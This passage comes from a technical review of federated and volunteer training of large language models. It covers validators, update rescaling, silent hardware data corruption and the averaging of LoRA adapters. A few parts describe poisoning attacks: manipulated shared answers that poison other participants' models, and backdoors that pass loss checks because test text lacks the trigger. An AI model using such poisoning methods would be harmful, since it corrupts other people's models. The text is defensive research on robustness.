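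*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a much larger model from scratch without approving participants. At least 70 took part over the whole run, each with eight or more data-centre chips. Clients took 30 local steps per round and sent only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, stored in two bits each. They shrank the rest slightly and added it to their next update.

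A validator decided which updates to use:

1. It checked that the client was responding and had the current model.
2. For a random selection of clients, it measured how much each update lowered the loss on a small batch of text.
3. It compared the improvement on the client's assigned text with that on other text. A client whose update helped more on other text got a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work.
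4. It combined these results with the client's past ranking and chose at most 20 updates.
5. Before averaging, clients rescaled the updates relative to their median length, so that no single one could dominate.

On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates and the system used 16.9. Some of the unused updates had failed the checks and others were surplus, so the difference is not a count of malicious clients.

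Lidin and colleagues compared the result with other models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gives 25%, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where it trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | Internet, approved clients | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, approved clients | 24.2% | 63.7% |
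| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as models of its size trained in data centres, though those models are far behind today's best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unreliable clients, because the models also differ in their training text and methods.

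The run is better evidence of robustness to dropouts than to attackers, since the paper does not report a controlled attack. Rescaling limits the damage a hostile update can do. If all 17 updates have the same length, replacing one honest update with a hostile one moves the average by at most 2/17, or 12%, of that length. But a loss test may miss a backdoor, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger. The validator also has to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, though that matters less when the text is public.

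The median would fail here even without attackers. Each client sends a non-zero value for only 1.6% of parameters. With 17 clients, the median is zero unless at least nine of them send a value for the same parameter, which can happen for at most 3% of parameters. The median would therefore discard nearly everything the clients had learned. A rule that treats each update as a whole, such as the geometric median, would not have this problem.

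### Volunteers with consumer hardware

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The run lasted 40 days, from May to June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Volunteers supplied 330 machines, with about 60 connected at any time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

The system divided the model into seven stages, and each volunteer's machine held one. Each piece of text passed through one machine per stage. Machines in the same stage trained separate copies of it. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

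Several safeguards kept unreliable machines from doing harm:

- An admission service checked each machine's memory, connection speed and software.
- A new machine usually started from outdated parameters. It spent 400 steps only receiving averages, then 100 steps training without contributing to them.
- A machine that failed in two of its last three averaging rounds removed itself.
- Only the operator's own machines computed the averages, and they also ran the first and last stages.

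The loss ended at 2.41. It stayed slightly above the loss of a data-centre run with the same design, which covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. When many volunteers left at once near step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

This tolerance had a limit when Avraham and colleagues tested Agora on a model with about a billion parameters. They made machines fail during averaging, and training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the rounds. It recovered after the faulty machines left. DiLoCo, by contrast, lost half its updates with little harm. One likely reason is that Agora's failures hit the same machines repeatedly, whereas DiLoCo's were random. In Agora, a parameter that misses its turn to be averaged also has to wait another 400 steps. The 85% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single run in which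 the kind and frequency of failures kept changing.

Another experiment had a problem similar to downlink noise, in that the gradient belonged to the wrong copy of the model. In backpropagation, a machine first processes the text and later computes gradients from the result. When a different machine in the same stage computed the gradients, it used slightly different parameters, and the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher than when the same machine did both.

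Dividing a model into stages also lets a hostile machine corrupt the intermediate results it passes on, so that honest machines compute wrong gradients from them. A robust rule that compares only the machines in one stage cannot correct these gradients. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes checking the intermediate results stage by stage. Agora relies on admission checks and signed credentials, and its paper does not report an attack on the training itself.

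In reinforcement learning, machines can exchange written answers instead of updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that malicious machines could poison other participants' models by sharing manipulated answers, with success rates of up to 100% within 50 iterations. Checking the probability the model assigns to each answer, or having another language model judge it, stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long.

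### Hardware that computes wrong values

A defective processor can return a wrong result without any error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

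Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

In the first test, they corrected the faulty machine after each part of the computation so that errors could not accumulate. Three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the worst one, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers, which relate words to each other, were wrong in the forward pass. Another machine got fewer than one value in 100 trillion wrong, and only in one type of computation. Errors often came in bursts and varied enormously in size. In their worst steps, one machine's wrong values were off by an average of 2% and another's by a factor of about ten trillion.

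The errors in the complete gradient were much smaller. In the worst step, the error was 5.1% of the gradient's length on the worst machine and 0.8% on the median one.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while they trained a model from scratch. The loss was nearly identical on all machines, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine, at similar speeds on most machines however often the errors occurred. They concluded that the errors push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate. A different path is not necessarily worse, since changing the order of the training data also produces one.

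A faulty machine can occasionally ruin a model completely during fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task. The team fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on six sets of questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one set, where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, one faulty machine's model scored zero because the loss jumped near the end of training. On other machines, the loss jumped earlier and the models recovered.

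The study trained each model entirely on one machine. If one client in 16 were faulty, averaging would divide its error by 16, and rescaling would limit an enormous update. A slow drift would be harder to detect, because after hundreds of local steps it might look like normal variation between honest clients.

The loss curve is also a poor way to detect errors, which can continue for a long time without affecting it. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect the errors reliably, and recommend repeating some of the computation on another machine. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious parameter changes and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that forward-pass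 errors do lasting damage mainly in the part of the attention layers that determines which words to relate. Repeating that computation and adding two other safeguards kept training close to normal and took 1.7% to 6.8% more time.

### Averaging low-rank adapters

Organisations that want to adapt an existing language model to their private data can avoid sending billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

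$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 8 have about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately, as FedAvg would, gives the wrong result. Suppose both are single numbers. One client sends $B = 1$ and $A = 3$, and the other sends $B = 3$ and $A = 1$. Both want to change the weight by 3. The server averages each number to 2 and changes the weight by $2 \times 2 = 4$. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the general formulas, from which the error works out as

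$$\bar B\bar A - \frac1n\sum_i B_iA_i = -\frac1n\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)$$

where $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the averages. This error arises with perfect hardware and honest clients. It has no reason to average to zero, and adding similar clients does not remove it. *FLoRA* (2024) states that it becomes much larger than the real update as clients are added. With ten clients, 90% of the terms in $\bar B\bar A$ do combine one client's $B$ with another's $A$, but those terms are wrong only to the extent that clients differ. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over successive rounds.

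Several methods avoid the error:

- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) adds the missing difference to the frozen weights. In the example, that is $-1$. The correction is a much larger matrix than the adapters.
- *FLoRA* stacks the clients' matrices side by side instead of averaging them, so the stacked matrices grow with the number of clients.
- *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) freezes $A$ and trains only $B$. The formula then gives zero, because all clients have the same $A$. But *FedLoVA* (2026) notes that this can prevent the model from reaching the best solution.

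Clients with less memory may use adapters of lower rank. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a client cannot hold all of the shared adapter, so it starts each round from an incomplete copy. Like a downlink error, the incomplete copy affects the client's training from the first step.

Noise is also more complicated than in ordinary training. If errors $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$ affect the two matrices, the change becomes

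$$(B+\xi_B)(A+\xi_A) = BA + \xi_BA + B\xi_A + \xi_B\xi_A$$

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* found it significantly worse than the noise in full fine-tuning once the standard deviation exceeded 0.5. Freezing $A$ removes this term as well. Systematic errors also multiply, so if a receiver misjudges an analogue channel and makes every value 11% too large, the product is 23% too large.

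A bad client needs to corrupt only one of the matrices. If nine of ten clients send $B = A = 1$ and the tenth sends $B = -19$ and $A = 1$, the average $B$ is $-1$, which reverses the change. Robust rules can also misjudge honest clients if they compare the matrices directly. The pairs $(B, A) = (1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ produce the same change but are far apart, so a rule such as Krum would treat the clients as if they disagreed. The server should compare the products instead.

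### What has been tested on language models

| Earlier finding | Evidence from language models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Many local steps reduce communication | Runs with up to 72 billion parameters | Few direct comparisons with ordinary training at full size |
| Randomly missing updates do little lasting harm | Controlled tests up to 400 million parameters, and an 8.6-billion-parameter run with constant turnover | Tolerance depends on how the system averages |
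| Unequal participation biases the model | Not tested in these runs, which spread public text across clients | Private text whose owners are often offline |
| Robust rules limit attackers but struggle with uneven data | Loss scoring and rescaling in a 72-billion-parameter run | Controlled attacks, and comparisons with the median or Krum |
| Downlink errors can cause lasting harm | A related effect with mismatched copies at about one billion parameters | Analogue transmission of large models |
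| Small zero-mean errors are tolerable | Real hardware faults, mostly harmless but once ruinous | Long runs in which only some clients are faulty |
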